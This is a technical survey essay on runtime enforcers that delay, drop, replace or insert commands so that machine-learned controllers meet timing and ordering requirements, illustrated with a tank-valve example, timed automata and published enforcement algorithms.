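# Runtime enforcement of timing and ordering requirements on learned controllers

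## Learned controllers and requirements about time and order

Runtime enforcement keeps a program within a stated requirement while the program runs. A small component, the enforcer, sits between the program and the machine it controls. The enforcer can pass on, delay, drop or replace each command, or add commands of its own, so that what reaches the machine satisfies the requirement. This is useful because the enforcer follows a short written specification that people can check, even when the program itself is far too complicated to check, as machine-learned programs usually are.

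Many requirements on machines are about time and order. A valve that has just opened must stay open for a few seconds, or it wears out early. A car that has stopped for a school bus may move off only after the bus has folded in its stop arm. A controller can violate these requirements by issuing a sensible command, such as close or drive, two seconds too soon.

### How a learned controller chooses its commands

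A learned controller is a program whose choice of commands comes from training, usually of a neural network, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The common training method is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, set out the loop. At step t the controller receives an observation s_t of its surroundings and picks a command a_t. The environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}, with a probability that depends on the old state and the command, and produces a number, the reward r_{t+1}. Then the next step begins. The rule that leads from states to commands is the policy, and training adjusts the policy so as to make the expected *return* as large as possible:

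R = Σ γ^t r_t, summed over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how heavily later rewards count. On a physical machine, steps usually come at regular intervals, and each step is called a tick. A controller running at ten ticks a second makes 864,000 choices a day.

A policy of this kind uses only the current observation. If the observation does not include how long ago the valve opened, the policy cannot distinguish two seconds from four, no matter how much it is trained.

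### Why good averages and passed tests leave rare errors

Even with the right observation, a controller can make a rare mistake with little effect on its return, because the return is a sum. Suppose it receives one point a second and loses 100 points whenever it closes a valve too early. Making that mistake once in a thousand hours lowers its average return from 3,600 points an hour to 3,599.9.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how often well-trained controllers fail. They ran controllers for four standard simulated tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving a weak car out of a valley, and walking on two legs) from 100,000 random starting conditions each. The controllers failed 226, 164, 56 and 112 times, respectively. These rates partly reflect the study's design, since the team retrained each controller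 until it had at least one failure and fewer than 500. The team also checked that even the hardest starting conditions had a solution, so the failures were due to the controllers. Random testing took an average of about 490 runs to find the pole controller's first failure and about 2,180 to find the car's. The car fails if it has not reached the flag within 200 steps, so its failures are missed deadlines. The reward was little help in finding failures. On the pole task, every successful run earns the same reward, so a start that nearly ends in a fall scores as well as an easy one.

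How many passed tests would be enough? Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, answer this for programs with random behaviour, trained policies among them. If one run violates the requirement with probability p, then k independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^k. To push that below some small ε, the tester needs roughly

k > ln ε / ln(1 − p).

If a violation occurs in one run out of a hundred, a 98% chance of seeing it requires 390 runs. If it occurs in one run out of a thousand, a 99.9% chance requires just under 7,000. The number of runs grows in inverse proportion to the probability of a violation, so a one-in-a-million violation requires about 6.9 million runs at 99.9%. The result applies only to the conditions that the test reproduces.

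In September 2025, a Waymo driverless taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, past the extended stop arm and near students who were getting off. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) and says that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), Waymo claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, and independent analysts agree that its cars are safer.

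The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the error to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict other road users' movements. After the update, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for the bus as an obstacle to the bus and drive it out of the way before the stop arm had retracted. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo had updated every affected car by mid-November 2025, yet Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents came after the fix. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. The filing does not identify which parts of the software are trained, so the fault cannot be attributed to a neural network. The case still matters because the cars repeatedly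 made an ordering error despite an excellent average record, and a repair inside the controller did not clearly end it.

Engineers can act on such an error in different places. A monitor observes the run and reports whether the requirement holds, without changing anything. An enforcer changes the stream of commands so that the requirement holds. A training penalty reduces the reward whenever the controller breaks the requirement during training, which makes later violations less likely. But Alshiekh and colleagues point out that punishing unsafe commands does not guarantee that they disappear from the final policy, so their enforcer stays on after training.

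### Order, minimum times and deadlines

The simplest requirement on a sequence of events concerns only their order, such as B only after A, as with the bus and the car. Other requirements set a minimum time, as in "hold for at least 3 seconds". In *Time for Timed Monitorability*, Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s. Its control program had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes, and they think a monitor for this rule might have saved lives. A deadline sets a maximum time, as in "within 10 seconds" or their own example, "every request is answered within 745 ms".

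An enforcer can prevent a controller from violating a minimum time requirement by blocking any command issued too early. A controller misses a deadline by failing to issue a command, so the enforcer has to supply one, which is considerably more demanding than blocking.

### Timed words and timed automata

The theory defines such requirements exactly in terms of events. An event is anything the enforcer detects happening at a definite time, whether a command such as *open* or an occurrence in the environment such as *alarm*. A timed word is a finite sequence of events with non-decreasing times, such as (open, 1.0)(close, 4.5). The theory treats a requirement as the set of timed words that satisfy it.

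A timed automaton describes such a set using a finite number of *locations*, which record what matters about the past (say, whether the valve is open), and a finite number of *clocks*, which all advance at the rate of real time. Each transition leads from one location to another and carries an event name, a *guard* (a condition on the clocks, such as x ≥ 3) and possibly a *reset* (which sets chosen clocks to zero). Grosen and colleagues write the automaton as a tuple (Q, Q₀, Σ, X, Δ, F) of locations, initial locations, event names, clocks, transitions and accepting locations.

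A run starts in an initial location with every clock at zero. When an event arrives, each clock has advanced by the time since the previous event. The automaton takes a transition labelled with that event whose guard holds for the current clock values, then resets the clocks that the transition specifies. It accepts a finite timed word if a run on it ends in an accepting location. Grosen and colleagues work with infinite words, for which acceptance depends on the locations that the run visits infinitely often. The automaton is deterministic if it has one initial location and the guards of transitions that leave the same location on the same event never overlap, so that every word has at most one run.

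### The valve

Take a tank with an inflow valve and a sensor that raises an alarm when the level is high. The controller issues *open* and *close*; the environment produces *alarm* and *clear*. There are two requirements:

- (R1) Once opened, the valve stays open for at least 3 seconds.
- (R2) From 10 seconds after a high-level alarm until the alarm clears, the valve is closed.

One clock x is enough for R1. The automaton starts in Closed, and both Closed and Open are accepting.

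| Location | Event | Guard | Reset | Next location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | open | none | x := 0 | Open |
| Open | close | x ≥ 3 | none | Closed |
| Open | close | x < 3 | none | Violated |

No other event changes the location or resets the clock. A second *open* while the valve is already open therefore does not restart the three seconds, and no transition leads out of Violated.

Now compare the word (open, 1.0)(close, 4.5)(open, 6.0)(close, 9.0) with a word that differs only in its last event, (close, 8.2).

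| Event | x on arrival | Guard that holds | x afterwards | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open at 1.0 | 1.0 | none needed | 0 | Open |
| close at 4.5 | 3.5 | x ≥ 3 | 3.5 | Closed |
| open at 6.0 | 5.0 | none needed | 0 | Open |
| close at 9.0 (first word) | 3.0 | x ≥ 3 | 3.0 | Closed: accepted |
| close at 8.2 (second word) | 2.2 | x < 3 | 2.2 | Violated: rejected |

People seldom draw automata by hand for long requirements. They write a formula in a temporal logic, and software translates it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of steps with operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). With one step per second, Alshiekh and colleagues write the three-second rule for a similar valve as

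G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

The formula means that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it is also open at the two steps after that. Because the duration is expressed in steps rather than seconds, the same rule at ten steps a second needs 29 conditions after the arrow instead of two.

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued signals and writes time bounds on the operators. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, use the example

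G(req ≥ 3 → F[0,5] gnt ≥ 3),

which requires that whenever the request signal is at 3 or more, the grant signal reaches 3 within 5 time units (F is "eventually"). STL can also measure by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. If a signal has to stay at or below 1.1, a curve that peaks 0.048 under the limit gets the value +0.048, and one that overshoots by 0.198 gets −0.198.

Unlike R1, R2 can be violated by the passage of time alone. Its automaton needs a clock y, reset at the alarm, and locations that record both the valve's position and whether the alarm is on. An *open* at y ≥ 10 with the alarm still on is a violation, but so is leaving the valve open as y passes 10, even though no event marks it. The word (open, 0)(alarm, 5) is not a violation at time 6 but is one at time 16, with no new events. Grosen and colleagues therefore judge a timed word together with the current time,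 and their monitor has three possible verdicts: satisfied, violated or inconclusive. One of their examples requires an *a* within the first 10 seconds and no *b* within the first 20. After an *a* at 3 and some other event at 7, the verdict is inconclusive, but if nothing more happens, it is "satisfied" by time 22.

### Safety, co-safety and everything else

What a monitor or an enforcer can do depends on when the verdict becomes final. A *safety property* is a requirement whose every violation becomes evident at a definite moment, after which no continuation can repair it. R1 and R2 are both safety properties. In R1's automaton, Violated is a trap location, meaning that no transition leads from it back to an accepting location.

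A *co-safety property* is the counterpart of a safety property. It is satisfied once something good happens in finite time, and nothing that happens later can change that. "The valve opens at some point" is an example. A deadline on a single event, such as "the valve opens within 10 seconds of the start", is both a safety and a co-safety property, because the verdict is final after 10 seconds at the latest. "Every request is answered within 745 ms" is only a safety property, because another request can always come.

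A *regular timed property* is the set of timed words that some timed automaton accepts, and it need not belong to either class. For example, each *open* makes "the run ends with the valve closed" false, and the next *close* makes it true again. Grosen and colleagues show that, over infinite runs, every finite observation is inconclusive for "every request is eventually granted", so a monitor for this property would always report "inconclusive".

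R1 and R2 are each easy to satisfy alone, but together they restrict the controller sooner than either would. Suppose the alarm sounds at time 0 and the controller opens the valve at time 8. R1 then requires the valve to stay open until 11, while R2 requires it to be closed from 10. At time 8 the controller has violated neither requirement, and if the alarm clears at 9, it won't violate either. But the controller has no control over the alarm, and if the alarm stays on, the controller will have to violate one of the requirements. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this kind of situation to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The last opening that is safe whatever the alarm does comes 7 seconds after the alarm sounds, a limit that neither requirement states.

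## What an enforcer may change and what it can then guarantee

Whether an enforcer can ensure that the valve meets R1 and R2 depends on what it may do to the commands. The weakest kind can only shut the controller down. Each additional power lets an enforcer guarantee more requirements, but also makes it easier to disrupt a controller that was already working correctly.

### Halting

The theory began in computer security, with enforcers that could only stop the program. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) described them as *security automata*. A security automaton runs alongside the program and reads each step just before the program takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state, it takes the transition and the step goes ahead; otherwise, the enforcer terminates the program. Schneider's first example, which forbids sending messages after reading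 a file, needs only two states, and the state that follows a file read has no transition for sending. Deleting the transition to Violated turns the automaton for R1 into a timed version of this, because it then has no transition for an early *close*.

The only requirements that an enforcer can enforce exactly by halting a run are safety properties. The enforcer observes only the run so far, so it has to stop the run as soon as the requirement is violated, even if later steps could have repaired the violation. It also has to reject every bad run after finitely many steps. "The run ends with the valve closed" cannot be enforced exactly this way, because the enforcer would have to forbid the first *open*, even if a *close* would follow.

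Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that every safety property can be enforced in this way if the empty run satisfies it and a program can decide whether a given finite run does. Schneider had already given an example of a safety property that cannot be enforced, the requirement that no user wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the program stops, so halting cannot enforce this limit. Halting does work if the limit counts execution steps instead. The two results are compatible because Ligatti and colleagues assume that the enforcer can block every action, and the passage of time is not an action in their model.

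Security automata are suitable for machines only where stopping is harmless, although Schneider saw no obstacle to using them in safety-critical systems. If the enforcer halts the valve controller because of an early *close*, the valve stays open permanently. This satisfies R1, but the tank fills until the alarm sounds and R2 fails.

### Soundness, transparency and the silent enforcer

Two conditions define what it means to enforce a requirement. Let σ be the run that the controller attempts and τ the run that the enforcer lets out. In the formulation of Ligatti and colleagues, for every σ:

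- *Soundness*: τ satisfies the requirement.
- *Transparency*: if σ already satisfies the requirement, then τ is equivalent to σ.

The designer decides what "equivalent" means. Under the strictest definition, τ must equal σ. A looser definition allows differences that have no effect, such as closing a file once instead of twice.

Soundness alone is too weak, because an enforcer that outputs nothing can satisfy it. If the valve starts closed and never receives an *open*, it never closes too early and is never open during an alarm. This enforcer is therefore sound for both R1 and R2, but the tank stays empty. An earlier report, *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), calls soundness without transparency *conservative enforcement* and notes that it permits this. Schneider describes the same problem in terms of the requirement. Enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original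 one too, and the strictest rule forbids every run.

An enforcer can also violate a requirement by outputting nothing. For example, if the valve must open within 10 seconds of the start, an enforcer that has output nothing by second 10 has violated the requirement.

### Dropping, inserting and holding back

The 2003 report distinguishes four machines. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an *edit automaton* can do both. At each step, an edit automaton either outputs a command of its own or removes the incoming one, depending on its state and the incoming command. It passes a command by outputting a copy and removing the original, replaces a command by outputting a different one and removing the original, and halts the controller by removing every command from then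 on.

An enforcer that can both drop and insert commands can enforce more than safety properties. It holds commands back while the program continues as though they had taken effect, then releases them all once they complete an acceptable sequence. This works for every *renewal property*, a requirement that an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. If acceptable beginnings keep occurring, every command is eventually released; otherwise, the output ends at the last acceptable beginning. For example, "the run ends with the valve closed", extended to infinite runs by this definition, is enforceable because every *close* completes an acceptable sequence.

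Holding commands until the sequence so far meets the requirement can fail with two valves. Suppose every valve that opens must eventually close, and the controller always opens one valve before closing the other. Every valve does close, but after the first *open* at least one valve is always open. The sequence so far therefore never meets the requirement, and the enforcer would hold the commands forever.

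Delaying actions can also break timing requirements. Given the word (open, 1.0)(close, 4.5), an edit automaton for "the run ends with the valve closed" stores the *open* until the *close* arrives at 4.5, then releases both at once. The valve receives the right commands in the right order, but zero seconds apart, so R1 fails. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that an enforcer can't hold back an action whose effect depends on when it happens. It also can't simulate sending an email and then wait for the reply.

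An enforcer for timed requirements must therefore also choose when to release events. Renard, Falcone and colleagues describe enforcers as delayers that store events and release them later, spaced so that the output satisfies the requirement. In the example, releasing *open* at 4.5 and *close* at 7.5 would satisfy R1 with the least delay. Any such delay changes the timed word, so defining transparency as strict equality is too demanding. Pinisetty, Jéron and colleagues instead require the enforcer to change the input as little as possible. They also require *optimality*, meaning that each output comes as early as possible. The section on delaying and dropping commands gives the algorithm.

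Holding commands back may also put the controller in a situation that its training never covered, such as still observing a closed valve just after commanding *open*.

### Commands already sent, commands due now

A database can undo a transaction. A machine cannot un-open a valve, so anything that the enforcer has released stays part of the run. Pinisetty and colleagues include this among the *physical constraints* on an enforcer that delays. Write E(σ, t) for what the enforcer has let out by time t after seeing the events σ. If σ′ continues σ and t′ is at least t, then

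E(σ, t) is a prefix of E(σ′, t′).

As new information arrives, the enforcer can add to its output but can't change what it has already sent. While it can't yet determine whether a command is acceptable, holding the command is the only way to keep the options of sending and blocking it.

Many controllers are *reactive* systems, which read their inputs and must produce an output at every tick. *Instantaneity* requires the enforcer to answer each command with exactly one command in the same tick, so it can only pass the command or replace it. Implantable medical devices are one example, and Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues enforce timing requirements on them using synchronous programming, in which programs run tick by tick. The 2003 report has a related but weaker condition, *precise enforcement*, which requires the enforcer to pass each command of a correct run before it processes the next.

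Replacement is enough to enforce R1. When the controller outputs *close* too soon, the enforcer outputs *stay open* for that tick instead. But replacement works only if some command is acceptable, and Schneider points out that under certain safety properties, a system can reach a point where no command is.

The following table compares the operations on one early command, *close* at 8.2 after *open* at 6.0.

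| Operation | What the valve receives | What the operation can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | open at 6.0, then nothing more | safety properties that only a command can violate |
| Drop | open at 6.0, then later commands as usual | the same, without ending the run |
| Delay | open at 6.0, close at 9.0 | minimum times, and some requirements that fail for a while and then hold again |
| Replace | open at 6.0, "stay open" at 8.2 | requirements for which every tick has an acceptable command |
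| Insert | open at 6.0, close at 8.2 (no help here) | deadlines |

Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* that inputs are harder to handle than the commands discussed so far, because they come from the environment. An enforcer can hide an input from the program, and can supply a default value if the program would otherwise wait forever. But hiding the high-level alarm from the valve controller does not change how much water is in the tank.

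Every guarantee also assumes that the controller cannot bypass the enforcer. Schneider requires that the enforcer observe every relevant step and that the program be unable to alter the enforcer's memory. If a second wire ran from the controller to the valve, the guarantees would no longer hold.

### Good, currently good, currently bad and bad

To decide whether to release a command, the enforcer follows the automaton for the requirement and works out which state the output would reach. For a timed automaton, a state consists of a location and the current clock values. Each state falls into one of four classes, depending on whether it is accepting and which states can still follow it.

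| Class | Accepting now? | States that can follow | If a command would lead here, the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | yes | only accepting ones | releases it and can stop checking |
| Currently good | yes | some non-accepting ones | releases it and goes on checking |
| Currently bad | no | some accepting ones | holds it until the stored commands reach an accepting state |
| Bad | no | only non-accepting ones | never releases it at that time: it delays, drops or replaces it, or halts |

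R1 has no good states, because another early *close* is always possible. Closed and Open are currently good at all clock values, and Violated is bad. For "the valve opens at some point", the initial state is currently bad, and the first *open* leads to a good state, after which the enforcer no longer needs to intervene. For "the run ends with the valve closed", Closed is currently good and Open is currently bad. Safety properties have no currently bad states, so an enforcer for them never needs to store commands while waiting for a later repair.

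With clocks, a state can change class without any event occurring. Under R2, an open valve during an alarm is currently good at y = 9.9 and bad once y exceeds 10.

### Minimum times and deadlines

Enforcing R1 by delay relies on three premises.

1. Only a *close* at x < 3 can violate R1. Waiting with the valve open never does.
2. *Close* is a command, so it passes through the enforcer before it reaches the valve.
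3. Waiting makes the guard true. The clock x reaches 3 without anyone's help, and the guard x ≥ 3 then remains true until the valve next opens.

The enforcer delays the *close* command until x = 3. It doesn't have to predict anything or issue commands of its own, and the controller waits at most 3 seconds.

R2 differs in each respect. Take the earlier word (open, 0)(alarm, 5), with no further events.

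1. The violation comes at 15 without any command.
2. The enforcer cannot stop or slow time.
3. Halting, dropping, delaying and replacing all act on a command that the controller has issued, and after the alarm there is none.

None of these operations can close the valve, so the enforcer has to issue *close* itself, by 15 at the latest.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues turn this reasoning into a proof for enforcers that halt. They divide actions into *controllable* ones, which the enforcer can prevent, and *only observable* ones, such as clock ticks, which it can see but not prevent. Their example of a minimum time, that no login may follow a failure for at least 3 time units, is enforceable because the enforcer can count ticks and block logins until enough have passed. Their example of a deadline, that a delivery must follow every request within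 3 time units, is not enforceable. One request followed by three ticks satisfies the deadline, so the enforcer has to accept that sequence. It must then also accept a fourth tick, because it can't prevent ticks, but the fourth tick makes the request overdue.

The step "has to accept it" relies on transparency. An enforcer that blocked every request would never miss a delivery, and one that never let the valve open would satisfy R2 without inserting anything. So a deadline of the form "after A, do B in time" needs an inserted command only if the enforcer is also supposed to let A happen. A deadline that runs from the start has no triggering event to block, so the enforcer can't avoid it this way.

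Basin and colleagues generalise safety by requiring that every violation be traceable to an action the enforcer could have prevented. An algorithm can decide whether a requirement written as a finite automaton has a halting enforcer, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so large instances may be impractical to solve. No algorithm can decide this for every requirement written as a context-free grammar.

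Deadlines are easier to enforce when the controller outputs the valve's position at every tick, because the enforcer can replace "open" with "closed" at the right tick instead of inserting a command. If the controller stops producing output, for example because it crashes, the enforcer has to insert the missing command.

### R1 and R2 together

An enforcer for both requirements needs three rules:

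- Hold each *close* until x ≥ 3.
- Drop each *open* while the alarm is on and y > 7.
- Issue *close* at y = 10 if the valve is open and the alarm is still on.

The middle rule comes from the 7-second limit found earlier. It ensures that whenever the enforcer inserts a *close*, the valve has already been open for 3 seconds. A sample run illustrates all three rules.

| Time | Controller or environment | Clocks that matter | What the valve receives |
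|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | none | open |
| 2 | close | x = 2 | nothing yet |
| 3 | nothing | x = 3 | close, held since 2 |
| 5 | alarm | y = 0 | nothing |
| 6 | open | y = 1 | open |
| 15 | nothing | x = 9, y = 10 | close, inserted |
| 16 | open | y = 11 | nothing: dropped |

The enforcer can wait until the last moment to insert anything, which gives the controller time to act. For deterministic automata, Grosen and colleagues show how to compute the shortest time after which a verdict can become final, so software can calculate how long the enforcer can safely wait. Right after the alarm at time 5, the enforcer has 10 seconds under R2.

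Connecting a separate enforcer for each requirement in series would not have worked. Schneider shows that halting enforcers can be combined to enforce all their requirements, but this does not hold for enforcers that delay and insert. In the earlier case of an alarm at 0 and an *open* at 8, both enforcers pass the *open*, and the enforcer for R2 inserts *close* at 10. If the enforcer for R1 comes second, it holds that *close* until 11 and R2 is violated. If it comes first, the *close* reaches the valve 2 seconds after the *open* and R1 is violated.

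The combined enforcer loses some transparency, because it drops the *open* from the word (alarm, 0)(open, 8)(clear, 9)(close, 12) even though this word satisfies both requirements. Any sound enforcer has to interfere with this word, because at time 8 there is no way to tell that the alarm will clear. The four classes don't reveal the danger either, because the state after *open* at 8 counts as currently good due to a continuation that only the environment can bring about. When some events are uncontrollable, computing the limit in the general case means solving a game against the environment.

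### When the inserted command does harm

An enforcer that issues its own commands can itself cause accidents. Shutting a valve quickly can send a pressure surge through the pipe and may leave an upstream pump working against a closed line. R1 and R2 cover neither hazard, so an enforcer can satisfy both requirements while damaging the plant. Unlike dropping a command, which leaves the machine doing what it was already doing, inserting one starts a new action based only on the specification.

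The usual answer is to restrict insertion to a fallback that engineers have verified separately. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this. It has a complex controller that performs well but cannot be verified, a simple controller with a proof that it keeps the machine safe, and a switch between them. The switch hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the states from which that controller can keep it safe. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) also mentions using enforcement to steer a system to a stable state where safe, well-understood procedures can take over. For the tank, the fallback might be to stop the pump, close the valve at a tested speed and keep it closed until the alarm clears.

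I think this answers the objection for the tank, but only partly for machines in general. The proof covers a model of the machine. If the valve takes 2 seconds to shut, the enforcer has to issue *close* at y = 8, and the last safe opening moves from 7 seconds after the alarm to 5. If a worn valve sometimes takes 4 seconds, R2 fails even though the enforcer acted correctly. The enforcer must also compute the command in time, and according to the 2003 report, some monitors cannot finish the necessary computation within the real-time window. Finally, the kind of fallback needed depends on whether the machine has a safe resting state. A tank can rest with its valve closed, but an aircraft in flight has no such state, so its fallback has to be a controller that can keep flying it.

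## Enforcement by delaying and dropping commands

For R1, one subtraction gives the release time of an early *close*. Requirements with more locations and guards need an algorithm, and a group around Srinivas Pinisetty, Yliès Falcone, Thierry Jéron and Hervé Marchand has been developing one since 2012. Software turns the designer's timed automaton into an enforcer that delays events without reordering them. The group calls this enforcer a *time retardant*.

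*Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2012) covered safety and co-safety properties, and *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2014) extended this to every regular timed property. The enforcers in both papers could only delay events. *Runtime enforcement of regular timed properties by suppressing and delaying events* (Falcone, Jéron and colleagues, 2016) let the enforcer drop events as well.

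### Three descriptions of one enforcer

The group describes each enforcer at three levels. The *enforcement function* is the E(σ, t) of the previous section, which specifies the output but not how to produce it. The *enforcement monitor*, a transition system with memory, produces this output step by step. The *enforcement algorithm* implements the monitor's rules in code. The 2014 paper proves that the function is sound, transparent and optimal, and that the monitor's output equals the function's at every moment.

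The monitor's memory consists of two queues. The first contains events that have arrived but have no release time yet, and the second contains events that have one. When an event arrives, the monitor adds it to the first queue and looks for release times for everything in that queue. In the 2014 version, these times must meet four conditions:

- The events keep their order, and none is missing.
- The gap before each event is at least as long as it was in the input.
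- The first event leaves no earlier than the present moment.
- The complete output, including everything already released or scheduled, satisfies the requirement.

If several solutions exist, the monitor chooses one that finishes earliest, breaking ties by the shortest first gap, then the shortest second gap, and so on. It then moves the events to the second queue. If no solution exists, it waits for the next event and tries again.

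The algorithm divides this work between two concurrent processes. The *store* process receives events and computes their release times. The *dump* process takes the first event from the second queue, waits until its release time, sends it and moves on to the next.

Pinisetty and colleagues illustrate this with a shared resource. Grants and releases must alternate, starting with a grant, and each release must follow its grant by 15 to 20 time units. Suppose a grant arrives at 3, a release at 13, and further grants at 16 and 21. The store process can't schedule the first grant alone, because a grant without a release violates the requirement. When the release arrives at 13, the enforcer can output the grant immediately and the release at 28. The grant from 16 waits for a release, but the next event is another grant. Two grants in a row violate the requirement at any spacing, so the first queue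 can never be scheduled again. After 28, the enforcer outputs nothing, even if every later event is correct.

### When the enforcer may drop an event

The 2016 enforcer avoids this permanent silence by dropping the event that makes the queue hopeless. Two rules limit what it does:

1. It releases events as early as the requirement allows.
2. It drops an event only if no continuation could satisfy the requirement with that event included.

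In the resource example, it would drop the grant from 21 and keep the one from 16, which the next release could still complete.

An example from the group's tutorials illustrates both rules. Each transaction must contain one *op1* and one *op2* and finish within 10 time units. A third operation, *op*, may occur in between, and any two operations must be at least 2 time units apart. The input, with the time written first in each pair, is (2, op1)(3, op1)(3.5, op)(6, op2).

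| Time | Arrives | What the enforcer does | What the machine receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | op1 | stores it | nothing |
| 3 | op1 | drops it | nothing |
| 3.5 | op | stores it | nothing |
| 6 | op2 | schedules op1 for 6, op for 8 and op2 for 10 | op1 |
| 8 | nothing | releases the next event | op |
| 10 | nothing | releases the last event | op2 |

At time 2, the enforcer stores *op1*, because only a later *op2* can complete the transaction. Rule 2 lets the enforcer drop the second *op1* on arrival, because no continuation can repair a transaction that contains *op1* twice.

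The transaction becomes complete when *op2* arrives at 6, so *op1* can occur at 6 at the earliest. Because of the minimum separation, *op* then follows at 8 and *op2* at 10. Dropping *op* as well would have finished the transaction at 8, but rule 2 forbids this because *op* does no harm.

The output meets the 10-unit limit whether the limit is measured from time 0 or from the first operation. If it is measured from time 0, there is no slack. If *op2* had arrived at 6.5, the three operations could not have finished before 10.5.

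The gap between *op* and *op2* shrinks from 2.5 units in the input to 2 in the output. The 2014 version does not allow gaps to shrink, so once the enforcer delays an event, it must delay every later event by at least as much. In the 2014 paper's example, which requires at least 5 units between requests, the enforcer delays a request from time 5 to time 9. Every later event then also leaves at least 4 units late, even if it arrives after a long pause.

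### Correct inputs that arrive too late to release

An enforcer that waits for the end of a transaction before releasing its beginning can miss the deadline for the beginning. Pinisetty and colleagues give the example of a request that must come within 5 time units and a grant that must follow by 10. A request at 3 and a grant at 7 meet both deadlines. But the enforcer cannot release the request until it has seen the grant at 7, when the request is already 2 units overdue. It therefore outputs nothing, even though the input was correct.

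The 2014 paper calls such properties *non-enforceable*. The enforcer remains sound for them, but it may block a controller that has behaved correctly. Letting the enforcer shorten gaps would not help, because the request has already missed its own time limit.

### Predictive enforcement

The enforcer could have released the request at 3 if it had known that a grant was coming. *Predictive Runtime Enforcement* (Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues, 2016) gives its enforcer a description of the inputs that can occur, as well as the requirement. The enforcer can then release an event immediately if every input still possible leads to a correct output. Without this description, it behaves like an ordinary enforcer.

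If a grant always follows a request within 4 units, a request at 3 can leave at 3 and the grant can leave at 7, so the correct input passes unchanged. In the resource example, if a release were known to always follow a grant within 20 units, the first grant would leave at 3 instead of 13, and its release at 18 instead of 28.

These two calculations apply the idea to timed requirements, where the theory is less developed. The proofs that Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues checked with the Isabelle theorem prover cover only ordering requirements, and their journal paper only discusses extending the method to timed ones.

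For a learned controller, the harder problem is obtaining a description of the command sequences it can produce. A neural network doesn't come with one, and logs of past runs record only what it has done so far. If the enforcer lets a grant through because it predicts a release, and the controller never issues the release, the enforcer can't take the grant back. Prediction therefore makes an otherwise unconditional guarantee depend on the controller's behaviour, which the enforcer was supposed to prevent. Predictions are safer when they rest on something other than the network, such as ordinary code around it that always follows one command with another.

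### What the computation costs

The theory assumes that the enforcer computes release times instantly. To check how closely practice matches this assumption, Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues (2015) implemented the method in *TiPEX*, using about 1,200 lines of Python and libraries from UPPAAL, a verification tool for timed automata. TiPEX also generates automata from common patterns, combines them and produces random event sequences for testing.

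The team measured the search for release times, the step that takes the most computation, on a 2.2 GHz Intel Core i7 with 4 GB of memory. The totals below are averages over 10 runs, and the last column divides them by the number of events.

| Requirement | Events | Total search time | Time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 units between requests (safety) | 10,000 | 9.9 s | 1.0 ms |
| | 70,000 | 72.5 s | 1.0 ms |
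| Grants and releases alternate, 15 to 20 units apart (neither safety nor co-safety) | 10,000 | 16.4 s | 1.6 ms |
| | 70,000 | 117.9 s | 1.7 ms |
| A grant directly after a request, at least 6 units later (co-safety) | 100 | 3.4 s | 34 ms |
| | 700 | 169.2 s | 242 ms |

For the safety property, the enforcer decides on each event as it arrives, so the time per event stays constant. The co-safety sequences were deliberately hard, because only the last event made a correct output possible. The enforcer had to search the whole queue again after each arrival, so seven times as many events took about fifty times as long. The last search is the slowest, and it delays the release of the whole queue. In similar tests in the 2014 paper, the last search took 0.68 seconds for a sequence of 900 events.

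Pinisetty and colleagues consider a delay of about 1 ms acceptable when the time limits in the requirement are above 0.1 seconds, since the error is around 1%. For the valve's 3-second limit, the error is about 0.03%. But the 1 ms delay is an average, and a machine with hard deadlines needs a bound on the worst case.

TiPEX was also limited to automata with one clock, so it could not have enforced R1 and R2 together. Its queue could grow without limit while it waited for a transaction to finish, a problem that Pinisetty and Jéron later addressed with finite-memory enforcers. The tool processed prepared sequences, so engineers would have to implement the delay themselves to use it on a running system. The paper suggests doing this by suspending the thread that issues the command. If the same thread reads the sensors, a learned controller would stop observing the machine while its command waits.

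### Stale commands

All these enforcers rely on the assumption, explicit in the 2014 paper, that delaying an event does not change later events. Falcone's *On the Runtime Enforcement of (Timed) Properties* lists similar assumptions for edit automata. The next action must still arrive after the enforcer suppresses one, and no action may depend on data from another.

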